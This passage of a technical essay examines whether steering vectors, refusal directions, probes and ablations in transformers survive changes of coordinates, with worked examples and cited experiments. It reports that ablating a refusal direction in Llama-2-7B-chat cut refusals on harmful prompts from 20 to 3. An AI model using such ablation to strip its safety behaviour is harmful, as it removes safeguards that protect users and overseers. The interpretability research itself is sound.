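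Arditi and colleagues also chose among candidate vectors by their effect on behaviour. In a rotated copy of the model, every candidate would get the same score as before, so they would choose the same layer and token position.

They then used the chosen vector in two ways, and Yao and colleagues point out that these rely on different parts of it. Steering by addition depends on the length and sign of v, since doubling v pushes twice as far and replacing it with −v reverses the steering. Directional ablation uses the length-1 vector r and depends only on the line along which r lies, so replacing r with −r leaves h − r(r·h) unchanged. Both experiments count as evidence for "a single refusal direction", although they test different objects, a vector and a line. The ablation formula also contains a dot product, so it still holds after a rotation but not after every invertible A.

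### What happens to a single coordinate

Let v be the vector with 1 in entry 17 and 0 everywhere else, in a model with d = 4,096. After a rotation Q, v' is the 17th column of Q. If the rotation is dense, so that it mixes every coordinate with every other, this column has thousands of nonzero entries. Its length is still 1, so its squared entries add up to 1 and a typical entry has a magnitude of about 1/√4096 = 1/64, or 0.016. For a random rotation, the largest magnitude would usually be about 0.06.

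A researcher who used to raise coordinate 17 by 10 now has to change all the coordinates, typically by about 0.16 each, some up and some down. The new list gives no sign that the change involved only one coordinate in the old basis. Yamins and Nayebi make the corresponding point about reading coordinates. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of old ones, and after a generic dense change of basis, none is a multiple of a single old one.

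Signed permutations are less disruptive because they move each entry to a new position, sometimes flipping its sign, without mixing it with other entries. In Sweeney's example, coordinate 17 of one model equals minus coordinate 203 of another model that computes the same function, so raising one corresponds to lowering the other. Steering the second model at coordinate 17 would change a different part of the activation, and steering it at coordinate 203 without flipping the sign would push in the wrong direction.

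"Coordinate 17" can also mean two things that follow different rules. One is the number in entry 17, which is a score, and the other is the axis along which a researcher pushes to change that entry and no other. If a change of basis turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + h₂, h₂), we recover the old first entry by subtracting the new second entry from the new first, so its read-out vector is (1, −1). But pushing along the old first axis still means adding a multiple of (1, 0). Under rotations the two vectors always have the same entries, which is why the name rarely causes trouble in the residual stream.

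### Re-describing the model and rotating the vector

The quantities that have stayed the same so far did so because the model and the vector changed together. Rotating only one of them is a different kind of intervention. The table gives all four combinations for h = (2, 1), w = (3, 1) and strength 2, where "rotated" means the researcher has also converted the activation and the probe.

| Model's coordinates | Vector added, before multiplying by 2 | Score after steering |
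|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | 13 |
| Rotated | (0.71, 0.71) | 13 |
| Rotated | (1, 0) | 9.83 |
| Original | (0.71, 0.71) | 12.66 |

The top two rows describe the same intervention in two ways, while the others describe different interventions. Adding (1, 0) in the rotated model is equivalent to turning the arrow 45 degrees clockwise in the original, and adding (0.71, 0.71) in the original turns the arrow 45 degrees anticlockwise. The last score happens to be close to 13 because the probe responds nearly as strongly to this arrow as to the original arrow. Whether a different arrow has a similar effect depends on the particular model, so the conversion rules cannot determine it.

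In high dimensions, an unconverted vector usually points further from the correct direction. If someone randomly rotates a model's 4,096 coordinates and steers with the old list of numbers, the push along the correct direction is typically about 1/64 of what was intended, and it is as likely to be backwards as forwards. If steering then failed, it would be because the researcher had used the wrong vector, so the failure would not be evidence that the original steering result depended on coordinates.

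Venkatesh and Kurapath make the same distinction when they note that their re-description requires new weights, so nobody can carry it out by steering a frozen model. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) puts this distinction to practical use by rotating the residual stream between layers. The rotation would not change what the network can compute if the trainable weights on either side could absorb it. The method therefore freezes one matrix, which both embeds the tokens and scores the vocabulary, to give the rotation a fixed reference.

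### The sceptical argument

With these rules in hand, the suspicion that the refusal direction is an accident of notation can be put as an argument:

1. Rewriting a model in rotated coordinates leaves its behaviour unchanged.
2. Whatever differs between two such descriptions of a model is not a fact about the model.
3. The components of the refusal direction differ between the two descriptions.
4. Therefore, the refusal direction is not a fact about the model.

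The claim about behaviour is a theorem for the permitted changes. The principle in line 2 also has support. Yao and colleagues adopt it almost word for word, and Mazaheri gives an example. Mazaheri doubled the residual stream of Qwen3.5-9B from layer 20 onwards and compensated elsewhere, which changed no logit by more than 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Yet a published measure, the average sensitivity of a late activation to an earlier one in the same coordinate, exactly doubled at layer 19. It would be odd to call that doubling a discovery about the model. The principle is open to challenge, since training may affect some coordinates differently from others, but the argument fails even if we accept it.

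Line 3 is also true, as the change from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) shows. The three premises imply that the *components* of the refusal direction are not facts about the model. But the sceptic can reach line 4 only if the vector itself differs between the descriptions, and it does not. The list (1, 0) in the old coordinates and the list (0.71, 0.71) in the new ones describe the same arrow, computed by the same procedure and with the same effect when added. If the list had stayed at (1, 0) while the coordinates turned, it would have described a different arrow.

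Rotating the coordinates changes the components of every activation h and of a probe's read-out vector w, but the score w·h, which is computed from those components alone, is the same in every basis. Changing components therefore don't show that a vector is not a fact about the model. If they did, the model's activations and the probe's read-out vector would not be facts about the model either.

Venkatesh and Kurapath make a similar argument in an appendix, where they prove that steering with Av in the rewritten model matches steering with v in the original. They conclude that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that the available evidence cannot determine a unique one, because v and Av are "geometrically distinct" and there are infinitely many choices of A. The proof is sound, but v and Av are the same vector written in two coordinate systems, just as (3, 4) and (5, 0) describe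 the same walk to the church. Behaviour alone does not determine which combination of weights and list a model uses. Researchers who compute steering vectors have the weights, however, and for a fixed model and set of prompts the difference in means has exactly one value. This objection does not apply to Venkatesh and Kurapath's main result, which they keep separate from the appendix and which concerns different vectors added to one unchanged model.

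The existence of a refusal direction can't be inferred from a network's behaviour alone. Two networks could give the same outputs without being related by any change of coordinates, and one of them might contain nothing like a refusal direction. A sceptic who counts only outputs as facts about a model could therefore reject claims about refusal directions. But those claims are about particular networks, so a differently built network is irrelevant to them, even if its outputs are the same.

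The argument does succeed against some claims, such as "the refusal direction is concentrated in a few coordinates". That claim depends on the components, so it can be true in one description and false in the other. Yao and colleagues list properties that every invertible change preserves, with or without a shift. Points on a line stay on a line, and a set of directions that spans three dimensions still spans three. So if two layers had parallel refusal vectors, the vectors would be parallel in every description that used the same A at both layers.

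### How much freedom to allow

Everything above assumes that a change of coordinates multiplies activations by a matrix. In *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, John Wentworth asks what would be left if we allowed any reversible transformation, with a different one at each layer. One of his examples is polar coordinates, which replace the entries of an activation with its length and some angles. If g is the transformation at some layer, we apply g to the output of the function before that layer and undo g before applying the function after it, so the network's behaviour is unchanged. Wentworth proposes that interpretability tools should assign the same meaning to the same structure whichever g we choose.

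In polar coordinates, steering is no longer the addition of one fixed vector, although the intervention still has the same effect. Adding (1, 0) to the activation (1, 0) gives (2, 0), which raises the length by 1 and leaves the angle unchanged. Adding it to (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which raises the length by 0.41 and lowers the angle by 45 degrees. Differences in means are affected more, because the means themselves can change. The ordinary average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), but averaging their lengths and angles gives the point (0.71, 0.71).

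Wentworth finds that little survives a change of coordinates. If a layer turns 512 numbers into 512 others through a summary of only 22, it does so in any coordinates. Near any single activation, nothing else survives, because we can choose coordinates on both sides of a layer that turn its matrix of sensitivities into any other matrix of the same size and rank. On a larger scale, the set of inputs that a layer maps to the same output also keeps its shape, in the loose sense that a circle cannot become a line. Wentworth guesses that the low-dimensional summaries would account for somewhat less than half of interpretability, and that the shapes would add a little more. He considers the loss of sparsity serious, because with so much freedom we can always find coordinates in which a layer looks sparse. He therefore looks for ways to restrict the permitted changes, and favours coordinates that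 do not shift wildly when the weights change slightly.

Commenters on the essay proposed other restrictions. One argued that the architecture already supplies a preferred basis, because functions such as ReLU act on each coordinate separately. The reply was that this singles out a set of axes only if we limit ourselves to linear changes of coordinates, since a nonlinear change could also alter the shape of the ReLU. Another commenter suggested allowing only rewritings that produce a neural network of the same kind, and noted that statisticians already study this as non-identifiability. For almost all ReLU networks, the only such rewritings are known to be those that reorder or rescale the units. The commenter warned that training may push real networks towards the rare exceptions, as the ease of pruning trained networks suggests.

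That suggestion is right for claims about steering. If a transformer were rewritten in polar coordinates, its layers could no longer simply add to the residual stream and would have to combine lengths and angles by some other operation. The result would compute the same function, but it would not be a transformer, and transformer software could not run it. If the rewritten model has to keep the addition, matrices are the natural candidates for the change of coordinates, and under a matrix a steering vector remains a vector.

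Someone in the thread also proposed finding preferred axes without relying on the given ones. The method sums the outer product of each activation with itself over many inputs and takes the eigenvectors of the sum. The activations are largest along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Someone replied that this is independent of coordinates only if the changes of basis are rotations. The proposal therefore works in a residual stream with RMSNorm, but it fails for the value vectors inside an attention head, where stretching the coordinates can make any axis the largest.

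## Angles, lengths and projections need an inner product

Calling a direction "orthogonal to refusal" is a claim about an angle. Angles depend on an inner product, which is a rule that turns two vectors into a number. Researchers nearly always use the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The length of x is then √(x·x), and the cosine similarity of x and y is x·y divided by the product of their lengths.

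Suppose a change of coordinates turns every activation h into Ah. The dot product of two converted vectors is

(Ax)·(Ay) = xᵀ(AᵀA)y

If a change of coordinates sends each vector x to Ax, the dot product in the new coordinates equals xᵀGy in the old ones, where G = AᵀA. When A is a rotation or reflection, G is the identity matrix and the dot product is unchanged. Other changes of coordinates, such as stretching, give a different inner product, so any result that depends on the inner product can change even if the model's outputs stay the same.

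### Angles, lengths and principal components

Suppose A doubles the second coordinate. It maps the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (1, 2) and (1, −2), whose cosine similarity is −0.6, an angle of about 127 degrees. A suitable A can give two vectors any cosine between −1 and 1, unless they are parallel, in which case their cosine stays the same.

In the residual stream, normalisation rules out uneven stretching, and a cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions stays 0.5 in every rotated copy of the model. Orthogonal directions may not act independently, and only interventions can show whether they do.

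Principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, also depend on the inner product. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 3 and 2, the first principal component lies along the first axis. Doubling the second coordinate raises its standard deviation to 4, so the first principal component moves to the second axis.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found that in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the read-out vector of the predicted token was nearly orthogonal to the main directions of variation in the residual stream. Finding those directions, the principal components, requires an inner product. So does comparing them with a read-out vector, which converts differently from activations under a change of coordinates. Both steps give equivalent results after the coordinates are rotated.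 However, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so a small cosine is informative only relative to that baseline.

Steering by addition uses only sums and multiples of vectors, so it has the same effect under every invertible A as long as the researcher converts v. But the effect depends on the coordinates if the recipe first rescales v to length 1. For v = (1, 1), the rescaled vector is (0.71, 0.71). After the stretch, v is (1, 2), which rescales to (0.45, 0.89), or (0.45, 0.45) in the old coordinates. The direction is the same, but the push is only 63% as large. Yao and colleagues point out that published methods differ on this step. Contrastive Activation Addition rescales its vectors to a common length across behaviours, while Activation Addition leaves them as they are, so the same coefficient can produce pushes of different sizes. Stating the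 strength as a multiple of the unscaled v avoids the dependence on length.

### Ablation in stretched coordinates

Directional ablation maps h to h − r(r·h). If r = (1, 1)/√2 and h = (2, 0), then r·h = √2, so ablation subtracts √2 r = (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1).

Now suppose a researcher follows the same recipe in a model whose second coordinate is twice as large. The activation h' is still (2, 0), but r becomes (1, 2)/√2, which rescales to the unit vector r' = (1, 2)/√5. Since r'·h' = 2/√5, ablation subtracts (0.4, 0.8) and leaves (1.6, −0.8). Halving the second coordinate converts this to (1.6, −0.4) in the old coordinates, whereas ablating in the old coordinates gave (1, −1).

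Both versions subtract a multiple of (1, 1), but the multiple is 1 in the original and only 0.4 in the stretched version. Suppose a later component applies the read-out vector (1, 1) to the activation. The result would be 2 without ablation, 0 after the original ablation and 1.2 after the stretched one. A researcher using the stretched version could then find that refusals persist and wrongly conclude that they do not depend on r.

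To carry out the original ablation in the new coordinates, we have to undo A, apply the old operator and then apply A again:

A(I − rrᵀ)A⁻¹ = I − (Ar)((A⁻¹)ᵀr)ᵀ

In this formula, r is both the vector that ablation subtracts, which converts like a steering vector, and the read-out vector that determines how much to subtract. In the example, Ar = (1, 2)/√2 and (A⁻¹)ᵀr = (1, 0.5)/√2. The read-out is √2, as before, so the operator subtracts (1, 2) from (2, 0) and leaves (1, −2). In the old coordinates this is (1, −1), the same result as ablating there.

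The converted operator is an oblique projection. As with an orthogonal projection, applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, but it does not move activations at right angles to the line they land on. Here it moves them along (1, 2) onto the line through (1, −2), and these vectors are not perpendicular because their dot product is −3.

The recomputed ablation has Ar/|Ar|² as its read-out vector instead of (A⁻¹)ᵀr. The two operators therefore agree exactly when

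(A⁻¹)ᵀr = Ar/|Ar|², or equivalently AᵀAr = |Ar|² r

So r must be an eigenvector of AᵀA, meaning that AᵀA only rescales it. In the example, AᵀA multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 4, so only ablation along one of the two axes would have the same effect in both coordinate systems. If A is a rotation, AᵀA is the identity matrix and every r qualifies. Every r also qualifies if A is a rotation combined with scaling by a constant c, because AᵀA is then c² times the identity.

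Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. The table adapts part of their list and adds the operations discussed here. Its entries apply when the researcher converts steering vectors and probes correctly, and recomputes principal components and ablations in the new coordinates.

| Measurement or operation | Rotation or reflection | Multiplying all activations by c | Any invertible matrix |
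|---|---|---|---|
| Adding αv | Same effect | Same effect | Same effect |
| A probe's score | Same | Same | Same |
| Number of dimensions that a set of vectors spans | Same | Same | Same |
| Cosine between two steering vectors | Same | Same | Can change |
| Principal components | Same directions | Same directions | Can change |
| Directional ablation | Same effect | Same effect | Can change |
| Length of a steering vector | Same | Multiplied by \|c\| | Can change |

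### Where stretching is possible in real models

An attention head's queries, keys and values can be stretched unevenly without changing the model's outputs, as long as other weights compensate. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of the keys stored for earlier tokens, chosen by their cosine similarity to other keys. Stretching the keys and compensating in the queries can change which tokens KeyDiff discards, so two models that are equivalent without KeyDiff may behave differently with it.

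Yao and colleagues propose a replacement for the cosine:

d(k₁, k₂)² = average of (q·(k₁ − k₂))² over the queries q that the model produces

This measures how much an attention score would change, on average, if one key replaced the other. It uses only products of queries and keys, which the model's function fixes, so it is the same for every permitted choice of coordinates.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) uses cosines to compare a head's output for a word such as "France" with its outputs for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama-3 8B, the word was closer to descriptions of its own class than to others in 86% to 98% of heads, depending on the dataset. If the outputs were taken before the head's output matrix, stretching the values could change these percentages without changing the model's behaviour.

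Yao and colleagues accept that these angles are facts about a trained model, since training produces particular weights, but they argue that a more general claim requires evidence that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs. Saurez and colleagues report consistent results for four models, which suggests that training tends to produce such angles, though the models' functions do not require them.

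Normalisation gains can stretch activations too. Suppose RMSNorm has gains of 1 and 2, and a researcher ablates the direction (1, 1)/√2 from the activation (2, 0) before RMSNorm. The result, (1, −1), already has a root mean square of 1, so RMSNorm only applies the gains, and the next component receives (1, −2). If the researcher instead ablates the converted direction, (1, 2)/√5, after the gains, the next component receives (1.13, −0.57). A report of an ablation or a cosine should therefore state whether the activations come from before or after the gains.

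Absorbing the normalisation gains into the next matrix leaves the residual stream unchanged, but the normalised activations are no longer scaled by them. Cosines measured after normalisation can therefore differ between a file with the gains absorbed and one that stores the same model with the gains separate, while cosines in the residual stream stay the same.

We can also stretch the final activations at the softmax layer, which turns the scores for the vocabulary into probabilities, because the tokens' read-out vectors can compensate for any invertible change. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that we can also subtract one fixed vector from every read-out vector. This changes all the scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same.

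Some of this freedom exists even without changing the model's architecture. If a transformer stores its unembedding matrix separately from its embeddings, we can double one gain in the final normalization layer and halve the matching column of the unembedding matrix. Every output stays the same, but the cosine similarities between the tokens' read-out vectors generally change.

### A warning from recommender systems

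Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied the same kind of rescaling in linear models that recommend items to users. Such a model learns a vector for each user and one for each item, and their dot product predicts whether the user will choose the item. Doubling one coordinate of every user vector and halving the same coordinate of every item vector leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the cosine similarities between items.

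Whether training determines a single scaling depends on the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the learned numbers small. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two learned matrices, any rescaling fits equally well. In one special case, Steck and colleagues found a valid scaling in which every pair of different items had a cosine of zero, so each item was similar only to itself. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three scalings of the same trained model gave very different patterns of similarity, although the dot products were identical.

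A separate penalty on each matrix, as in weight decay, makes the solution unique up to rotation, so the cosines are unique too. But Steck and colleagues left open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They proved their results only for linear models and expected similar or larger problems in deep networks.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the training objective, not the cosine. If a model has to use vectors of length 1, they can't be rescaled unevenly, because that would change their lengths. RMSNorm similarly limits rescaling in the residual stream, but it doesn't constrain the values inside an attention head of a standard Llama model.

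### Probe weights and mean shifts inside attention heads

Inference-time intervention steers a model inside its attention heads, so the difference between a read-out vector and a steering vector matters especially there. In the original study, *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B answer questions more truthfully. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and trained a linear probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time.

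They then steered the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. In each head, they added

ασθ

to the output before the head's output matrix. Here θ is a direction of length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α sets the strength. For θ, they compared the probe's weights with the shift from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. They also tried random directions and searched for the best α for each method separately.

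The table gives their main score, which multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, so that a model can't score well by declining to answer. The last column shows how much steering changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text.

| Direction | Truthful × informative | Change in predictions (Kullback–Leibler divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 0 |
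| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean shift | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Steering with the mean shift improved the score by 11.8 points, and steering with the probe weights improved it by 4.3, though the mean shift also changed the model's other predictions more. Li and colleagues suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. They also describe steering with the probe's weights as one step of gradient descent towards a higher probe score. But a gradient converts like a read-out vector, so taking a step along it assumes an inner product.

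Li and colleagues note that the best boundary between two classes need not be at right angles to the difference between their means. Suppose both classes have normally distributed activations with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If a and b are the two means, the best linear probe has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(a − b)

up to a positive factor. The probe gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. In the trained coordinates, w and a − b can therefore point in quite different directions.

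We can rewrite each head in coordinates that make Σ the identity matrix, because any invertible matrix can act on the values. In these coordinates, w and a − b are parallel, so both recipes would give the same steering direction and should get the same score. The gap between 34.8% and 42.3% is therefore a result about the coordinates in which LLaMA-7B's heads happened to be trained, as well as about truth. Real activations fit the assumption about distributions only roughly, so the two recipes would probably not agree exactly.

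The two recipes also differ in whether a change of coordinates alters what they add to the residual stream. Let W_O be the head's output matrix and v = a − b. If an invertible matrix N acts on the head's values, W_O becomes W_O N⁻¹ and v becomes Nv, so the added vector W_O v stays the same. The probe's weights w become (N⁻¹)ᵀw, so the model adds W_O N⁻¹(N⁻¹)ᵀw, which generally differs from W_O w.

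Li and colleagues scale the steering push by σ, which removes part of the dependence on length. If all activations in a head double, so do σ and the push. But because θ has length 1 and σ measures variation along θ with a dot product, stretching the activations unevenly can still change the size of the push, even when θ is the direction of the mean shift.

### Inner products from the unembedding matrix

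A rule that turns a probe's weights w into a nonzero steering vector in every coordinate system must also use something from the model that changes with the coordinates. One candidate is the unembedding matrix U, whose rows are the tokens' read-out vectors.

Park, Choe and Veitch use it to estimate what they call a causal inner product. They want concepts that can vary freely of one another, such as a word's language and its grammatical number, to be orthogonal. Their estimate uses C, the covariance matrix of the token read-out vectors across the vocabulary. For two activation changes x and y, the inner product is xᵀCy, and the matching way to convert a probe w into a steering vector is

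v = C⁻¹w

After a change of coordinates, w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw and C becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀCA⁻¹, so the rule returns Av, as a steering vector requires.

The squared length of a change Δ in the final activation, ΔᵀCΔ, is the variance of the resulting changes in token scores across the vocabulary. C⁻¹w is the direction that raises the probe's score by a given amount with the least variance in those changes. This variance weights every token equally, however improbable the token is in the current context. Park, Nief and colleagues' method for steering the final activation instead keeps the change in the output probabilities small. For a small change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about half the variance of the token score changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. These probabilities depend on the activation, so the suitable inner product does too.

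Yao and colleagues also report an objection by Golechha and colleagues to evidence that unrelated concepts are orthogonal under such an inner product. Vectors in high dimensions already tend to be nearly orthogonal, and choosing coordinates in which the vectors vary equally in every direction can also make them so. Near-orthogonality therefore does not show that training organised the concepts this way. The conversion rule v = C⁻¹w would still work in any coordinates, but we would need a separate test of whether v is a good steering vector.

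*Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) uses a closely related inner product to study how activations move through the layers of Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b. It sets G = UᵀU, so the length of a change Δ is the square root of the sum of the squared score changes. In 20 sets of matched prompts, emotional or moral wording bent the path of activations, more consistently in the LLaMA model than in Gemma. Manson notes that rotations do not affect this measurement. Other invertible changes of coordinates do not affect it either, as long as U is converted too.

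The main difference between UᵀU and C is that UᵀU does not subtract the average token vector, so it also counts changes that raise all scores equally. If Δ raised every score by 1 in a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, its length under UᵀU would be √128,000, or about 358, but the output probabilities would stay the same.

Absorbing the final normalisation gains into U leaves the residual stream unchanged but replaces U with UD, where D contains the gains. A calculation that reads U directly from the model's file would then give different lengths for the same activations. Including the gains in both versions removes this difference. Using UᵀU at earlier layers also assumes that a measure of distance that works for the final scores works there too, although later layers may transform the activation before the model scores the vocabulary. A refusal direction in layer 12 could have a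 small direct effect on the scores but a large effect through those later layers.

### Erasing a concept with the smallest edit

The activations can also supply the extra information. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method for removing a concept from activations so that no linear classifier can detect it better than one that always gives the same answer. The paper proves that this happens exactly when every class has the same average activation. For harmful and harmless requests, the averages a and b must therefore become equal.

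Any projection that removes v = a − b has this effect, including orthogonal directional ablation along v and the stretched version from the earlier example. These projections differ in what they do to the rest of each activation, and *LEACE* uses the one with the smallest average squared change.

"Smallest" seems to require a choice of inner product. But the paper's central theorem shows that a single linear operation minimises the average squared change under every inner product at once, provided that it removes all linear information about the concept. For two classes, its formula reduces to

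h → h − v (w·(h − μ))/(w·v), where w = Σ⁻¹v

Here μ is the average of all activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which we assume is invertible. The operation subtracts a multiple of the steering vector v, using the read-out vector w to set its size. v and w each keep their own conversion rule, so the result is the same in any coordinates.

Take v = (1, 1), h = (2, 0) and μ = (0, 0), and suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 4. Then w = (1, 0.25), w·h = 2 and w·v = 1.25, so the method subtracts 1.6v from h and leaves (0.4, −1.6). If we double the second coordinate, its variance becomes 16, v becomes v' = (1, 2) and w becomes w' = (1, 0.125). The method now subtracts 1.6v' and leaves (0.4, −3.2), which is (0.4, −1.6) in the old coordinates.

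In general, this is an oblique projection. It gives the same result as directional ablation if the activations have average zero and v is an eigenvector of Σ, because w is then parallel to v. Otherwise the two can give different results, as in the example, where directional ablation left (1, −1).

Although the theorem removes the need to choose a norm, the operation still depends on the choice of data, because adding more varied prompts can change Σ and μ. The smallest average change also may not be the one that best preserves the model's behaviour, because later layers can be very sensitive to some small changes.

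An experiment with several language models shows how much the choice of projection can affect causal conclusions. *LEACE* reports the effect of removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer, just after normalisation. It compares its new method with SAL, an earlier method that uses an orthogonal projection and does not adjust for correlations between features. The score is the model's prediction error in bits per byte of text, so higher is worse.

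| Intervention | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Removing a random subspace of the same size | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| *LEACE* | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 |

Both methods did far more damage than removing a random subspace, which is evidence that these models use information about parts of speech. But in the 7B model, SAL increased the error by 2.55 bits, more than twice the 1.04 bits for LEACE. *LEACE* attributes the difference to damage to other useful features and concludes that SAL alone would have overestimated the models' reliance on parts of speech. SAL also lacks the correction for the average activation, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the projection's angle.

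## Tests of steering after the basis has changed

If someone rewrites a model in new coordinates, a correctly converted steering vector must have the same effect as before, so a different effect would point to a mistake in the software. There may be no change of coordinates that turns one separately trained model into another, so nothing guarantees that a steering vector from one will work in the other. If it did work, that would be a finding about how models learn.

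### Relabelled copies of one model

Sweeney tested steering on TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, a small chat model with 22 layers and 2,048 coordinates. Sweeney changed the basis with a random signed permutation, which shuffled the coordinates and flipped the signs of about half of them. The test used steering vectors for three behaviours, each computed as the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of texts. The sentiment vector contrasted positive statements with negative ones, and the sycophancy vector contrasted answers that seek the user's agreement with honest ones. The refusal vector contrasted refusals of harmless requests with compliant replies, whereas the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues involves harmful requests.

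Sweeney measured each vector's effect by adding it with strength 2 and recording how much the log-probability per token rose for one prepared continuation relative to its opposite. The table shows how much this effect differed between the original model and the relabelled copy, averaged over all layers. The last column gives the average number of coordinates among the vector's ten largest entries in both models.

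| Behaviour | Mean difference in steering effect | Shared coordinate numbers in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.0000115 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy | 0.0000285 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.0000198 | 0 |

Two random sets of ten coordinates out of 2,048 would share 10 × 10/2,048, or about 0.05, on average. The steering vectors had the same effect in both copies, but a list of the largest coordinates in one copy did not help find the largest coordinates in the other.

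Sweeney also ran Arditi and colleagues' released code on Llama-2-7B-chat. The recomputed refusal direction had a cosine of 0.984 with the published one, an angle of about 10 degrees, when both were taken at layer 14 and the last token before the reply. The relabelling was a separate step, and both vectors were in the model's original coordinates, so this shows that the direction is reproducible.

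The code's selection procedure chose a different vector this time, from layer 12 and the second-to-last token. Ablating it at every layer cut refusals from 20 to 3 out of 20 harmful prompts. These 20 were among the 32 harmful prompts used to choose the vector, so the result is weaker evidence than the original evaluation, which used separate prompts.

When Sweeney relabelled the model's coordinates with a signed permutation, no logit changed by more than 3.36 × 10⁻⁵. Sweeney reports no overlap in top coordinate numbers for the group of checks that includes this one, and mapping the numbers back recovered all ten of the refusal direction's largest coordinates. Sweeney did not repeat the 20 ablated replies on the relabelled copy, but ablation must still work there because a signed permutation preserves the dot product.

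### Leaving out the signs

In a control experiment, Sweeney tested the effect of converting an object incorrectly. The experiment used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weight changes learned for one task and stored separately from the model. These changes convert by the same rules as the matrices they modify. The adapters classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the table gives their accuracy after Sweeney relabelled the underlying model.

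| Model and adapter | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with its adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Relabelled model, no adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Relabelled model, adapter unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Relabelled model, adapter reordered without sign flips | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Relabelled model, adapter reordered with sign flips | 0.944 | 0.950 |

For Qwen, the difference between 0.945 and 0.944 is one sentence out of 872. Without the sign flips, the adapter was no better than having no adapter, even though every number was in the right position. The two faulty conversions ranked in opposite orders on the two models, so the differences between them probably mean little. TinyLlama was tested on only 200 sentences, and its score of 0.770 reflects six more correct answers than it gave without an adapter.

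The same mistake would ruin a steering vector. If the correctly converted vector is (−4, 3) and someone forgets the minus sign, the result, (4, 3), has a cosine of −0.28 with the correct vector. With thousands of coordinates and random signs, the positive and negative contributions usually almost cancel, so the cosine is close to zero even though every coordinate has the right magnitude.

### What a guaranteed result can show

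The steering test on TinyLlama checks the software, since a faulty conversion would usually cause a far larger error. It also gives an example where the top-ten list changes completely but the vector's effect stays the same. The test would have succeeded for any vector, including a random one, because the algebra applies to all of them, so it is not evidence that TinyLlama represents sentiment or refusal in a particular way.

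Log-probabilities are a good measure for this purpose. If Sweeney had compared generated replies instead, a rounding difference of 0.00001 could have changed which of two tokens with almost equal scores was picked, and the replies could have been completely different from there on. But a shift towards a prepared continuation doesn't show how much steering changes the rate at which a chat model refuses, which is what most readers of a steering result want to know.

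A signed permutation also keeps the set of axes, so these experiments don't test steering after a dense rotation. No one seems to have published a test of steering on a densely rotated copy of a single language model. A researcher could easily run one by absorbing the gains, rotating the model by a random Q and checking that adding Qv changes the refusal rate as much as adding v does in the original. The proof already covers this case in exact arithmetic, so the test would mainly show whether rounding matters in practice. Models often run with only a few digits of precision, and a rotation changes which numbers the computer rounds.

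### Nine training runs of the same model

Pythia-70m is a small language model with six layers and a residual stream of 512 coordinates. Its developers released several versions trained independently from different random seeds. McCann (2026) compared nine of them in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* and concluded that their residual streams differ by a random rotation. Models related by an exact change of coordinates would give identical outputs, and separately trained models do not normally do so. The claim is therefore approximate, and only measurements can support it.

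McCann's test used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes how much of each direction to use, and its decoder adds them up. McCann trained one on the first model's activations and applied it to the other models at seven points in the residual stream. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

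Applied directly, the autoencoder had average scores between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the point in the network. From the output of layer 2 onwards the scores were negative, so guessing the average would have been better. McCann then fitted a rotation for each model at each point. Let aᵢ be another model's activation on token i and bᵢ the first model's activation on the same token, both with their averages subtracted. The fit, known as orthogonal Procrustes, finds the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

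|Ra₁ − b₁|² + |Ra₂ − b₂|² + …

The solution is R = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the sum of the matrices bᵢaᵢᵀ. After McCann rotated the other models' activations by R, the first model's autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

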